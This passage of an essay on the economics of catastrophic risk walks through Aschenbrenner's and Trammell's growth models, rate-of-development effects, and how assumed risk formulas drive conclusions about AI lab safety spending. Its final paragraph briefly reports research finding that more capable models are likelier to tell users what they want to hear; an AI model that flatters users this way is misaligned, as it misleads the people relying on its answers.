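### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Growth looks more promising when nobody is racing. Redwood Research argues that capability research increases how much usefulness a reasonable developer can give up for safety. If each extra bit of usefulness matters less than the last, a developer with a very useful model loses less by giving some up.

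Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft of a paper released the following year, applies the same idea to a whole economy. People and scientists work either on consumption, meaning everything people enjoy, or on safety. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is

δ = constant × C^ε / H^β

C is total consumption and H is total safety. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk.

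If safety gets a fixed share of the economy, C and H eventually grow at the same rate. Growth then makes the world safer if β is larger than ε, without anyone changing priorities. If ε is larger, growth makes the world more dangerous, and only a rising share for safety can stop this. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because the danger seems to have grown over the past century even though people have probably devoted a larger share of output to reducing it.

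A richer society has a reason to spend a larger share of its resources on safety, even if its people don't care about distant generations. The tenth restaurant meal of the month adds less pleasure than the first, but a longer life gives people more time to enjoy everything they can now afford. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, a person who consumes $20,000 a year might value a year of life at $80,000. By the same formula, someone who consumes $80,000 would value it at $800,000. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore worth 4 percent of a year's consumption to the first person and 10 percent to the second.

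The yearly risk then rises while people are too poor to pay much for safety, and falls once they are rich enough. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found it in models of pollution too. In the simulation, about 95 percent of workers produce consumption goods today, and in the very long run nearly everyone works on safety. Consumption per person still grows as safety takes a larger share of resources, because better technology more than makes up for the lost workers.

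In Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe can also be inevitable even if nearly everyone works on safety. This happens if ε is more than about 1.5 to 3 times β, where the threshold depends on how quickly research runs out of easy discoveries. Aschenbrenner considers this case "surprisingly possible".

### Passing through danger faster

If the world is on its way to becoming safe, faster growth can also lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk each year for the next 50 years and none after that, it has about a 61 percent chance of surviving. If growth were twice as fast and the dangerous period lasted 25 years, the chance would be about 78 percent. If growth stopped halfway, the 1 percent annual risk would continue indefinitely, making catastrophe almost certain eventually.

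Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster technological development increases consumption and reduces total risk, so there is a tradeoff between consumption and safety only above it.

The 2024 version simulates a world where the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, the yearly risk would rise at once to about 0.12 percent, but the chance of long-run survival would also rise, though by only 0.7 percentage points. People living through the jump would see the added danger but not the long-run benefit.

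Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that this is not an argument against regulation. In their model, much of the benefit of growth is that it leads people to choose strict safety rules sooner. The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. They expect that speeding up vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens, an example of differential progress, could do more good.

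### When faster growth is more dangerous

So far the danger has come from living with an existing technology, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If it comes from developing new technologies, developing them faster may not help. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of development raised to the power ζ, and the pace doubles, so that society makes the same progress in half the time.

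| ζ | Yearly risk | Time | Total risk from that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |

When ζ is 1, each discovery carries some risk, and the total risk depends only on the number of discoveries. Stopping is then the safest choice, but slowing down doesn't reduce the total risk. In the model, an ideal government makes speed safer because it responds to the higher risk with more precautions. In the simulated case, once those precautions have begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5. But this result depends on precautions that can cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring a city's wastewater for new viruses, rather than precautions like protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

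Frontier AI seems closer to this kind of risk, since much of the worry is about what the next model will do. Each new model also tends to need its own safety tests, and if labs shorten those tests to keep up, ζ could well be above 1.

Faster growth can also be harmful if safety improves with time rather than wealth. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures become steadily more effective over time, regardless of technology. Humanity's chance of survival is about 14 percent if technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, and zero if it grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.5. The field in the earlier example of safety researchers is partly in this position, because it needs five years to train a new supervisor.

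Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion about adoption. In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

Readers of the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, where Aschenbrenner presented the draft, objected that the graphs cover hundreds of years. If people build AGI within 50 to 100 years and it either ends civilisation or makes it secure, the benefits of growth would come too late to affect the outcome. One defender of the model replied that growth might still make people more safety-minded by the time they build AGI. On that view, it matters whether safety budgets or AI capabilities grow faster in the meantime, but the model can't be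 used to compare them because it has no separate AI sector.

Another reader pointed out that the world doesn't allocate its resources as one sensible planner would, and worried that rivalry between countries could change the results. This seems to me the most important objection, because the growth models rely on a choice about safety that the race models show rivalry can change. A planner who becomes richer buys more safety, but the six firms in the invented race above spend a smaller share of their resources on safety as they become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments already spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even their present citizens should want.

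### How much depends on the formula

Nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to estimate a risk function, so modellers have to assume one. The opening example assumed that only the ratio of safety to speed matters. Two other formulas also give a 50 percent risk when the lab puts 80 units into speed and 20 into safety, but they give different answers when the lab gets 50 more units.

| Assumed risk | Risk after growth at the same split | Share of new units needed to keep risk at 50% |
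|---|---|---|
| speed / (speed + 4 × safety) | 50% | 20% |
| speed / (speed + safety² / 5) | 40% | 10% |
| speed² / (speed² + 320 × safety) | 60% | 37% |

The second formula might suit a world where safety researchers build on each other's discoveries, and the third a world where each advance in capability makes the next one more dangerous. The two formulas differ in the same way as Aschenbrenner's cases, where growth at a fixed share lowers or raises the risk depending on which exponent is larger. A modeller can get either result by choosing the formula, so the percentages in these models are not forecasts.

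The models are more useful for identifying bad arguments. Someone who argues that richer labs will be safer has to explain why competition won't lead them to spend the new money on moving faster. The argument that slower is always safer needs an account of what will end the danger that already exists. These are claims about incentives, and they don't depend on whether the risk is 20 percent or 60 percent.

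Evidence about AI systems is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that larger models lost less helpfulness when trained to be harmless, while Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Labs could collect more direct evidence by recording how many serious failures their testers find in each new model as the budgets for speed and safety grow. If failures become more frequent or more severe while safety's share of the total budget stays the same, keeping that share constant is probably not enough.
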